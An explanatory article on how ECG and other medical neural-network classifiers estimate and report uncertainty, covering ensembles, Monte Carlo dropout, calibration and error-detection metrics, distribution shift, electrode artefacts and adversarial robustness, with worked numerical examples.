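# Uncertainty estimates of ECG and other medical classifiers under noise, distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs

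## How an ECG classifier estimates and reports its uncertainty

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Hospitals, wearable monitors and implants produce far more ECGs than clinicians can read, so neural networks now do part of the reading. A network can give each diagnosis an uncertainty score, which a hospital can use to choose which recordings a clinician should check. This works only if the score tends to be high when the diagnosis is wrong. Noise, a change of hospital or device, or a disease absent from the training data can make the score an unreliable sign of error.

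Wiedeman and Wang (2022), in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, trained the networks in a group to rely on different features of the ECG, hoping that what misled one would not mislead the rest. They tested these groups against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a recording designed to make a classifier err. They hypothesized that the benefit extends to ordinary noise, new patient populations and unfamiliar inputs, but did not test this. Judging that hypothesis requires knowing what a classifier's uncertainty estimate is, how software computes it and how researchers evaluate it.

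### What the recording shows

Each heartbeat appears on the trace as a short series of deflections. The P wave appears as electrical activation spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, marks the activation of the ventricles, which pump blood out of the heart, and the T wave marks their electrical recovery. A lead is one channel of the recording, and each lead records the same beat from a different direction. A standard hospital ECG has twelve leads, a portable Holter monitor has five to seven, and many devices for continuous monitoring have one. Patients also record ECGs at home for remote monitoring of conditions such as heart failure, and *From clinic to couch* (2026) notes that these recordings use few leads, in non-standard positions.

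Some ECG diagnoses depend on the heart's rhythm and others on the shape of the waveform. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire rapidly and without order, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes arrive at irregular intervals. This irregular rhythm is often visible on a single lead. A bundle branch block, a fault in the conduction path to one ventricle, changes the waveform's shape by widening the QRS complex. ST depression, a drop in the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, can indicate poor blood supply to the heart muscle.

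Wiedeman and Wang used two public ECG datasets. The 2017 PhysioNet Challenge recordings have one lead and four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm, and noise. The 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge (CPSC) recordings have twelve leads and nine classes, which cover both heart rhythm and the shape of the ECG waveform.

### From voltages to probabilities

The network's input is a list of voltages. In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) kept ten seconds of each twelve-lead ECG at 250 measurements a second, or 30,000 numbers per recording. Successive layers of the network turn these numbers into features, using weights adjusted during training to fit recordings with known diagnoses. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of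 each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. A patient can have atrial fibrillation and a bundle branch block at once, so Barandas and colleagues used a network with a separate probability for each of nine labels.

Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) argue in *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* that a softmax output only compares the available classes with each other, so an output of 0.99 should not be read as "99% sure". The outputs have to add up to 1 even for a recording that fits none of the classes, and one class can still score far higher than the others. *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels* contrasts such a classifier with a physician, who can look at a noisy trace and answer "I don't know".

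An ordinary network's class probabilities are an estimate of its uncertainty, and often quite a good one. They leave out whatever the network has failed to learn, which makes them overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of 53 papers on signals such as the ECG and the EEG, lists the belief that an ordinary network cannot estimate uncertainty as a common misconception. The review therefore recommends that every study of methods that need more computation include a single ordinary network as a baseline.

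### Deferral to a clinician

In deferral, also called rejection, the software withholds its answer on a doubtful recording and passes the case to a human. Wiedeman and Wang imagine a large monitored population in which a model gives every incoming ECG a class and a confidence, and a few experts read only the recordings with low confidence. In the version described by Barandas and colleagues, the experts' readings of the deferred cases also become new training data. Rejecting difficult cases is the most common use of uncertainty in the papers reviewed by de Jong and colleagues, appearing in about a third of them.

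Someone must set the cut-off above which a result counts as too uncertain. Barandas and colleagues used a chosen percentile of the uncertainty values on the training recordings and deferred every test recording above it. In *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12‐Lead ECGs*, Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues used software that labelled each suspected heart attack high-risk, low-risk or uncertain, and they set the cut-offs to keep the error rate below 10%. Conformal prediction sets such cut-offs using a separate set of calibration recordings. Its guarantee on the error rate assumes that later recordings follow the same distribution as the calibration set.

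The deferred recordings may also be hard for the clinician to read. In *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2021), cardiologists agreed less on ECGs with high model uncertainty (P < 0.001). It is reassuring that the uncertainty estimate picks out ECGs that experts also find ambiguous, but simulations of deferral, including Wiedeman and Wang's, usually assume that the human reads every deferred case correctly. When the trace itself is ambiguous, a second recording or a different test may help more than rereading the same trace.

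### Monte Carlo dropout and plain ensembles

Many different networks would fit the same training data about equally well, and training produces only one of them. If they all agree on a new ECG, it does not matter for that patient which one is used, but if they disagree, the training data do not determine the answer. The Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its probability given the data. That average is infeasible to compute for networks of realistic size, so practical methods use a small sample of networks.

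Monte Carlo dropout gets its sample of outputs from one network. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same ECG through the network many times with a different random selection each time, and average the outputs. The spread of the outputs indicates the uncertainty. A network trained with dropout needs no retraining, so Barandas and colleagues only had to run theirs 15 times per recording. Mobiny and colleagues used 100 passes, both for standard dropout and for their own variant, which removes individual connections instead of whole units. De Jong and colleagues point out that running a network this many times for every prediction can rule the method out for continuous monitoring.

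A plain ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Its answer is the average of the probabilities they output. Training takes up most of the computing time, and Wiedeman and Wang needed nearly six hours for each network. However, five or ten networks are often enough. De Jong and colleagues consider ensembles the state of the art for estimating what a model has not learned.

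Nothing in this procedure makes the members differ usefully. They are trained on the same examples and can learn to rely on the same misleading features, even from different starting points. Diversified ensembles are meant to fix this by having their members learn to rely on different features.

### Splitting the ensemble's uncertainty in two

An ensemble can give atrial fibrillation an average probability of 0.5 because every member's prediction is near 0.5, or because some members predict close to 1 and others close to 0. The entropy of the members' individual predictions can distinguish these cases.

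Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it peaks at ln 2, or about 0.693, when both have probability 0.5. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Barandas and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give bits, so their maximum for two classes is 1.

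For K members with probabilities p₁ to pₖ and average p̄, the split is as follows:

- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average;
- aleatoric uncertainty = (H(p₁) + … + H(pₖ)) / K, the average of the members' entropies;
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

Aleatoric uncertainty is meant to capture ambiguity or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty what the model has not learned. Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information between the diagnosis and the network's weights, which is how much knowing the true diagnosis would help identify the right weights. If all ensemble members make the same prediction, knowing the diagnosis would not help choose between them, so the mutual information is zero. Wiedeman and Wang used this mutual information as their uncertainty score.

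Here are four cases for an ensemble of three members:

| Members' probabilities of atrial fibrillation | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.268 | 0.425 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.663 | 0.639 | 0.056 | 0.583 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the second row, H(0.99) and H(0.01) are both 0.056 and H(0.5) is 0.693. Their average is 0.268, which leaves 0.425 of the total uncertainty for disagreement, the epistemic part. With two members at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the total is slightly lower but the disagreement is greater. A hospital that defers patients by total uncertainty would therefore rank these two cases in the opposite order from one that defers by epistemic uncertainty.

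The last row is the worrying one. If the patient does not have atrial fibrillation, all three members are wrong, yet the epistemic uncertainty is exactly zero and the total uncertainty is close to zero. Epistemic uncertainty depends only on how much the members' outputs disagree, so an error that all of them make with the same confidence does not increase it.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also harder to separate than their names suggest. Suppose three members score atrial fibrillation above normal rhythm by margins of −1, 0 and 1. Softmax turns these margins into probabilities of 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73, with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.074. Adding 4 to every margin leaves the differences between members unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 and the epistemic uncertainty falls to 0.006, because softmax compresses differences between large margins. De Jong and colleagues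 describe this effect and cite experiments in which the two uncertainty estimates rise and fall together across cases. They advise treating the two numbers as best estimates and consider it premature to build a system that orders a new recording for one kind of uncertainty and a human reading for the other.

ECG faults that would all be called "noise" in everyday speech can also cause different types of uncertainty. By the reviewers' definitions, a disconnected lead causes aleatoric uncertainty because the information is gone and no reader could recover it, whereas mains hum or a drifting baseline causes epistemic uncertainty because the heartbeat is still in the recording and a better model could find it.

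### Measuring calibration

No dataset records the correct uncertainty for a given ECG, so researchers evaluate uncertainty estimates by comparing them with the classifier's errors. The result depends on which comparison they choose.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the recordings to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. A bin with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.15. Many medical studies omit a calibration check. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*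 (2026), a systematic review, found a calibration measure in only 19 of 78 studies, with a median ECE of 0.08 on internal test data.

The Brier score is calculated from individual predictions. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A predicted probability of 0.99 scores 0.0001 if the patient has the condition and 0.98 if not, while 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Under such rules, a model scores better when its probabilities are calibrated and when they are close to 0 or 1 where the data justify it.

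### Measuring whether uncertainty finds errors

In deferral, the hospital sends the most uncertain recordings to the clinician first, so the ranking of the uncertainty estimates matters more than their values. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than every right one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

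Accuracy after deferral is closer to clinical use. It is the accuracy on the recordings that remain as the most uncertain ones are removed step by step. *Deep Neural Networks for ECG-Based Pulse Detection during Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* measured it with Monte Carlo dropout, for software that tells rescuers whether a patient has a pulse. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on patients with and without a pulse) rose by more than 1 point when the software answered only in the 95% of cases with the lowest uncertainty, and by more than 4 points when it answered in 80%. The curve of accuracy against the share of recordings removed depends on the classifier as well as on its uncertainty estimates, because a more accurate classifier starts higher. Barandas and colleagues therefore measured the distance between each method's curve and the curve it would have if it ranked all its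 own errors as the most uncertain cases.

Wiedeman and Wang also report three measures that they took from Mobiny and colleagues. All three need a threshold that divides predictions into certain and uncertain. Suppose that a classifier reads 100 recordings with this result:

| | Certain | Uncertain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Sum | 55 | 45 | 100 |

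The correct-certain ratio is the share of certain answers that are correct, here 45 of 55, or 81.8%. It equals the accuracy after deferral at this threshold. The incorrect-uncertain ratio is the share of wrong answers that are labelled uncertain, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Uncertainty accuracy is the share of all recordings that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, here 75 of 100, or 75%. If clinicians read the 45 uncertain recordings without error, 10 mistakes remain, compared with about 22 if the hospital had picked 45 recordings at random.

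A classifier that labels every answer uncertain gets a perfect incorrect-uncertain ratio, 40 of 40, but saves no work. Its correct-certain ratio is undefined because it labels no answers certain, and its uncertainty accuracy drops to 40%. The incorrect-uncertain ratio therefore means little without a measure of false alarms. Barandas and colleagues call this ratio uncertainty sensitivity and pair it with uncertainty specificity, the share of correct answers that the classifier labels certain. Uncertainty specificity is 45 of 60 in the table, and would be zero for the classifier that labels everything uncertain.

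Uncertainty accuracy has the opposite bias. A classifier that never flags anything scores its plain accuracy, which is 60% in the example and would be 99% if only one answer in a hundred were wrong. In *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021), an ordinary network beat Monte Carlo dropout on a closely related measure because errors were rare and dropout flagged more of the correct answers. Wiedeman and Wang's results show the same effect. On undisturbed PhysioNet recordings, their plain ensemble had an uncertainty accuracy of 81.7%, averaged over thresholds, but would have scored 83.8%, its plain accuracy, if it had flagged nothing.

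Uncertainty accuracy counts the 15 correct but uncertain recordings as failures, which is also disputed. In *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) proposed an earlier form of these measures for labelling regions of images. They hold that an uncertain model may or may not be accurate, for instance on a class it has rarely seen. Mobiny and colleagues agree, although their formula for uncertainty accuracy penalises correct but uncertain predictions. The problem grows with noise in the ECG, because a classifier will sometimes guess right on an unreadable trace and be penalised for reporting uncertainty, even though the warning was sensible.

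All three measures change with the threshold, so Wiedeman and Wang averaged each over thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling the uncertainty so that 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest values found during training. At any threshold, the incorrect-uncertain ratio is the share of wrong answers whose uncertainty lies above that threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, it equals the mean uncertainty of the wrong answers, with values outside the range cut off at 0 and 1. The plain ensemble's 13.8% on undisturbed PhysioNet recordings therefore means that the average uncertainty of its wrong answers was about a seventh of the way up the scale. Doubling every uncertainty value would roughly double this figure without changing the order in which patients were referred to the clinician. A single extreme training recording can also stretch the scale and lower the figure. Comparisons between ensembles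 on this measure therefore need a check against an AUROC or a deferral curve, neither of which depends on the scale.

### Calibration, error ranking and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a classifier that is right on 60 of 100 recordings and reports a confidence of 0.60 for every answer has an ECE of zero. But its AUROC for finding errors is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A clinician who used that confidence to choose cases to review would do no better than choosing at random.

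Another classifier with the same accuracy could attach 0.99 to each of its 60 right answers and 0.98 to each of its 40 wrong ones. Its ECE is about 0.39, which is very poor, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 1. A hospital that defers everything below 0.985 would catch every error. Yet on a two-class task, the Brier score is better for the previous classifier, which is useless for deferral, at 0.24 against 0.38 (lower is better).

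Poor calibration is comparatively easy to repair. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one constant before softmax, and the engineer picks the constant that best fits a held-out set of recordings. With two classes, this changes the confidences but not their order. De Jong and colleagues say that corrections of this kind cannot improve the separation of right from wrong answers. Mukhoti and Gal argue that ECE cannot show whether an ordinary network or a Bayesian one is guessing at random on a given input, because temperature scaling can make the two equally calibrated.

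Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are those for which none of the model's possible answers is right, such as a recording of a disease missing from its list of classes or a signal that nobody could read. Researchers also use the AUROC to measure how well a classifier detects these inputs. Here it is the probability that a random OOD recording has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, regardless of whether the familiar one is diagnosed correctly. The classifier that separated its 40 errors perfectly from its correct answers might still give a wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.99 when shown a heart attack, if its training data contained none, and its results on the 100 familiar recordings would not reveal this problem.

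In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2026) compared eight techniques on real pulse signals from optical sensors like those in smartwatches, with atrial fibrillation as one of the tasks. The best technique depended on the evaluation measure, on how the technique expressed its uncertainty, and on whether the team assessed reliability over the whole test set or within smaller groups of predictions.

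## Why resistance to adversarial attacks is not enough

Which recordings a model is tested on matters as much as which measure is used. Wiedeman and Wang tested only on unaltered and adversarially attacked recordings. Noise, a new device and an unfamiliar disease can each require a different response from a model, because the diagnosis it learned to give may or may not still be right.

### Attack, corruption, shift and unfamiliar input

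An adversarial attack starts with a clean recording and searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. A common rule limits the change in each voltage to a fixed amount, ε (epsilon). The altered trace still shows the same heartbeat, so the correct diagnosis does not change.

A corruption is noise or damage that nobody designed to fool the model, such as noise from muscle activity or a moving electrode, or a missing segment. The correct diagnosis is still the same as for the clean recording, as long as the trace shows enough to make it.

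*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness to corruptions and to attacks using the error set, which is the set of inputs the model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input is more than ε away from the nearest point in the set. A corruption test therefore samples random points, often far from the clean input, while an attack test searches for the worst point nearby.

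A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the deployment data, so it concerns a whole collection of recordings. Let X be a recording and Y its diagnosis.

- In a shift of inputs, or covariate shift, the mix of recordings changes but the diagnosis that belongs to each recording does not. In the notation of *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), P(X) differs between the two settings while P(Y|X), the probability of each diagnosis given the recording, stays the same. A new device or an older group of patients can cause this.
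- In a shift of disease frequency, or prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while each disease looks the same on the trace.
- In a shift of labelling practice, P(Y|X) changes because the people who label the data follow different rules. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists annotation policy and the annotators' experience as causes. Two hospitals might, for instance, disagree on how wide a QRS complex must be to count as a bundle branch block.

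The more likely diagnosis for the same ECG trace can change when a disease becomes rarer or more common. Suppose that half of the training patients had atrial fibrillation, and that a certain trace is nine times as likely to come from a patient with the condition as from one without it. The correct probability of atrial fibrillation is then 0.9. In a screening programme where 5% of people have the condition, the odds are 9 × 5/95, or 0.47, which makes the probability 0.32. A model that only became less certain would move from 0.9 towards 0.5 and still wrongly favour atrial fibrillation. Its probabilities need to be recalibrated for the new disease frequency, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends.

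A recording is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if none of the model's classes is correct for it. An unreadable trace is OOD for a classifier that can only choose among heart conditions, but not in the 2017 PhysioNet task, which includes a noise class.

The table gives the desired response in each condition. For shifted inputs and unseen classes, this response follows the goal in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024).

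| Condition | Right answer | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Same as for the clean recording | Keeps the answer, or defers if it cannot |
| Corruption | Same, while the trace still shows it | Keeps the answer in mild noise and grows less certain as noise hides the evidence |
| Shift in inputs | Follows from the trace as it did in training | Keeps its correct answers and defers its errors |
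| Shift in disease frequency | Can change for the same trace | Adjusts its probabilities to the new frequency |
| Shift in labelling practice | Depends on the local definition | Cannot detect the change from the trace; needs newly labelled local examples |
| OOD input | None of those available | Defers |

Other researchers use the terms differently. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also calls ECGs from new devices or patient groups out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) separates shifts that preserve the label from those that introduce new classes. For example, if a classifier tells apes from bears, a breed of ape missing from the training data still has a correct label, but a meerkat doesn't because it is neither an ape nor a bear.

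The difference affects a clinician's workload, because a model can diagnose an unfamiliar recording correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven algorithms for detecting unfamiliar images. None could reject a large share of the unseen classes without also rejecting many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A hospital with such a detector might send clinicians many recordings from a new device even though the model had read them correctly. Jaeger and colleagues therefore score a method on whether it catches the classifier's mistakes, whatever their cause. They compared methods on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and unseen classes, and the plain softmax probability did best overall.

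### What an attack test leaves out

The case against relying on attack tests has three premises:

1. An attack test examines only recordings close to a clean one, and it assumes that the right diagnosis has not changed.
2. Most failures in deployment lie further away and need no attacker.
3. Some failures occur because a different diagnosis has become right, or because none of the available answers is right.

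If these hold, a good score under attack does not imply reliable uncertainty in the other conditions.

Ordinary noise can be far larger than anything an attack test allows. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the noise has as much power as the heartbeat signal. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise*, Venton and Aston took a network trained on clean twelve-lead ECGs and tested it on recordings with added noise from physically active people. Its F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was roughly 0.5 at 0 to 5 decibels, about 0.3 lower than on the cleanest recordings. The "most" in the premise is the least certain part of the argument, because it is based on the size of such everyday disturbances rather than on a count of failures in hospitals.

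A change in disease frequency or labelling practice does not alter the voltages in a given recording. An attack test would still score the model against the old diagnosis, so it would miss the problem even with a much wider search for perturbations.

None of this shows that diversified ensembles do badly outside attack tests. Wiedeman and Wang base their hypothesis on the fact that neither of their two methods for making the members differ optimises against attacks. This makes it less likely that the members have merely learned to resist one type of attack, but they might still err on the same recordings when a loose electrode causes the errors.

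### Whether the worst case covers milder ones

An adversarial attack is a worst-case disturbance, so if no recording within a distance ε of the clean one causes an error, random noise of that size cannot cause one either. Ford and colleagues give a reason to expect some protection against larger disturbances as well.

Their reasoning starts with a linear model, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n numbers in an input. If the model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is

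d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and d is 0.23. The noisy copies themselves typically lie at a distance of σ√n. For small colour images with 3,072 numbers, that is 5.54, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error. For an ECG with 30,000 numbers, the same formula gives 17.3, about 74 times as far. Even rare errors in large random noise therefore imply an error very close to the clean input, where an attack can find it. To push that error further away, a linear model has to make fewer errors in noise.

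Neural networks are not linear, but on two image datasets Ford and colleagues found distances close to those the formula predicts. They also apply a theorem that bounds the median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error. For any model with an error rate μ below one half in noise of standard deviation σ, this distance is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). If the distance is 0.3 and σ is 0.1, the error rate in the noise cannot exceed 0.13%. A model that is robust around noisy inputs must therefore be accurate in that noise. But attack tests normally start from clean inputs, and the theorem does not guarantee that a model robust around clean inputs is accurate in noise.

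Adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, made a network for reading handwritten digits robust to small changes. But under Gaussian noise it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

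The link also depends on the type of corruption. In Ford and colleagues' tests on small photographs, adversarial training raised average accuracy across a range of corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%, with large gains on noise. But it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe loss of contrast, and from 76.6% to 44.2% on the most severe fog. This may be because most such training only shifts a network's sensitivity to different frequency bands, an explanation Wiedeman and Wang cite from earlier work. In Venton and Aston's experiments, protection did not carry over even between two types of ECG noise. Networks trained on noise from hospital recordings performed much like those trained on clean ECGs when the test recordings contained noise from active people.

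Ford and colleagues assumed throughout that corruption leaves the right label unchanged, so the link they describe does not extend to OOD inputs or to shifts that alter the right answer. They measured error rates, which do not show whether a model's uncertainty identifies the errors that remain. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that a shift in inputs made an image classifier's wrong answers much harder to separate from its right ones by their confidence.

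The link does give a strong reason to test Wiedeman and Wang's ensembles in noise. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had seemed to work only because they stopped the attack algorithm from finding errors, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a diversified ensemble resisted attacks but was no more accurate in noise, that would be a reason to recheck its attack results too.

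### Electrode motion that resembles an extra heartbeat

An electrode that moves on the skin can produce a deflection that looks like an ectopic beat, which is a heartbeat that starts outside the heart's normal pacemaker, often before the next regular beat is due. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* describes electrode motion as the most troublesome type of ECG noise because of this resemblance and because simple filters cannot easily remove it.

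Electrode motion is a corruption because it changes the recording but not the heartbeat, so the correct answer stays the same. Whether the model's uncertainty should rise depends on the number of leads. On a single lead, the deflection caused by motion may be indistinguishable from a real ectopic beat, in which case a good model should be unsure. In a twelve-lead ECG, a moving chest electrode disturbs only its own lead, whereas a real ectopic beat usually appears in several, so a model that compares the leads can reasonably stay certain.

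Strong noise can make an ECG recording out-of-distribution. PhysioNet's contributors made the test recordings by adding electrode noise to clean ECGs, at up to about four times the signal's power. They copied the beat labels from the clean versions, even where the noisy trace was unreadable. A classifier without a noise class should defer on such stretches, even though the database lists a correct label for every beat.

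### Swapped electrodes

Swapping two electrodes can change the apparent diagnosis without adding any noise. Lead I is the voltage at the left arm minus the voltage at the right arm, so swapping the arm electrodes inverts it. The chest leads stay the same, because each compares a chest electrode with the average of both arms and the left leg, and the swap does not change that average. The inverted lead differs from the correct one by twice the signal, far more than a small adversarial attack would change it.

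Krasteva, Jekova and Schmid (2019), in *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG*, cite electrode swaps in 0.4% of twelve-lead ECGs in ordinary clinical settings and 4% in intensive care. An arm swap can suggest a heart attack in the heart's side wall, or dextrocardia, in which the heart lies on the right side of the chest. *Myocardial Infarction Simulated From Improper Telemetry (MISFIT)* describes a man whose ECG after an operation showed apparent signs of a heart attack because of such a swap. A later ECG showed no such signs. Misplaced electrodes can also hide disease. The same report cites a volunteer with signs of an old heart attack whose ECG looked normal when researchers moved the chest electrodes up one rib space.

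An occasional lead swap is a corruption, while a clinic that always connected its device wrongly would create a shift in inputs. In both cases the right diagnosis is still the patient's real one, even though the trace appears to show another. Uncertainty should rise, but an ensemble's may not, because all its members can make the same confident error if the swapped trace closely resembles heart attacks in the training data. Existing ECG software can miss swaps too. In the hospital that *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* examined, the ECG machine recognised none of the misplacements that human readers had agreed on.

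An earlier ECG from the same patient can help where the uncertainty score does not. By comparing each recording with a correct earlier one, Krasteva and colleagues identified which electrodes had been swapped in 96% to 100% of cases, although they tested only 25 healthy volunteers. Software can then calculate the correct leads from the swapped ones, unless the swap involves the right-leg electrode. The standard leads do not contain that electrode's voltage, so the software has to estimate it.

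### A noisy recording of an unseen disease

A noisy recording of a disease missing from the model's classes is both corrupted and out-of-distribution. None of those classes is correct, so the model should defer whether or not the recording is noisy. But noise can make deferral less likely if the hospital ranks cases by epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two ensemble members assign a clean recording probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 for atrial fibrillation, and noise moves these to 0.35 and 0.65. Both pairs average 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats in each case. The epistemic part falls from 0.495 to 0.046 because the members now disagree less and each prediction is less certain. De Jong and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that current methods cannot predict epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is high. A hospital using Wiedeman and Wang's epistemic score would defer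 the clean recording before the noisy one.

Total uncertainty would flag both recordings but would not show the staff why. They might see the noise, repeat the ECG and get a clean trace of a disease that the model was not trained on. If all the ensemble members then confidently gave it the same familiar diagnosis, both total and epistemic uncertainty would be low. A clinician should therefore also read the repeat recording, even if the model is now confident.

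## How ensemble members are made to differ, and how they fared under attack

Research on adversarial attacks helps explain why members of a plain ensemble can make the same mistakes even though they start from different weights. Wiedeman and Wang based their two training methods on this explanation.

### Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

An attack computed against one network often fools another trained separately on the same task, which researchers call transfer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to patterns in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the class. A useful feature is robust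 if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each input, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds.

An invented ECG example shows how a feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose atrial fibrillation leaves a faint pattern across the 9,000 voltages of a 30-second recording. A feature that averages the voltages, with the signs flipped wherever the pattern is negative, equals +0.01 millivolts with the condition and −0.01 without it. Random noise of 0.1 millivolts in each voltage nearly cancels out in the average, leaving an error of about 0.001 millivolts, so the feature is almost always right. But an attacker who shifts every voltage by 0.02 millivolts against the pattern moves the average from +0.01 to −0.01, and the feature then indicates the wrong diagnosis. Random noise of the same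 size would move the average by only about 0.0002 millivolts.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features. They took small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a newly chosen class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these photographs classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set and 10% by chance. In a stricter version, all photographs of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on robust features would misclassify normal photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify normal photographs.

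The team also trained five network designs on the stricter set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network. This supports the idea that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features.

The account may not explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that do not use non-robust features, although those attacks do not transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, it may be hard to give ensemble members different weaknesses while they all use the same clinical signs.

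### Decorrelation

Wiedeman and Wang had earlier found that the features of separately trained networks were strongly related, and that weakening this relation made attacks transfer between networks much less often. During training, decorrelation penalizes this relation at the layer just before the class scores, which produces 64 numbers for each recording.

Two networks can encode the same information differently. One might have a feature equal to the width of the QRS complex, and the other a feature equal to twice that width minus a constant. Comparing the numbers directly would miss this, so the method uses linear regression to predict one member's features from the other's. Let SS_total be the sum of squared deviations of the predicted member's features from their averages, and SS_res the sum of squared errors that remain after the regression. The share of variation that the regression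 explains is

R² = 1 − SS_res / SS_total.

R² is 1 if one member's features follow exactly from the other's and 0 if the regression explains nothing. The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums:

L = ln(SS_total) − ln(SS_res) = −ln(1 − R²).

A tiny constant added to each sum avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The penalty is 0 when R² is 0, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.30 at 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.99. It rises as much between 0.9 and 0.99 as between 0 and 0.9, so training most strongly discourages members that are nearly copies of each other.

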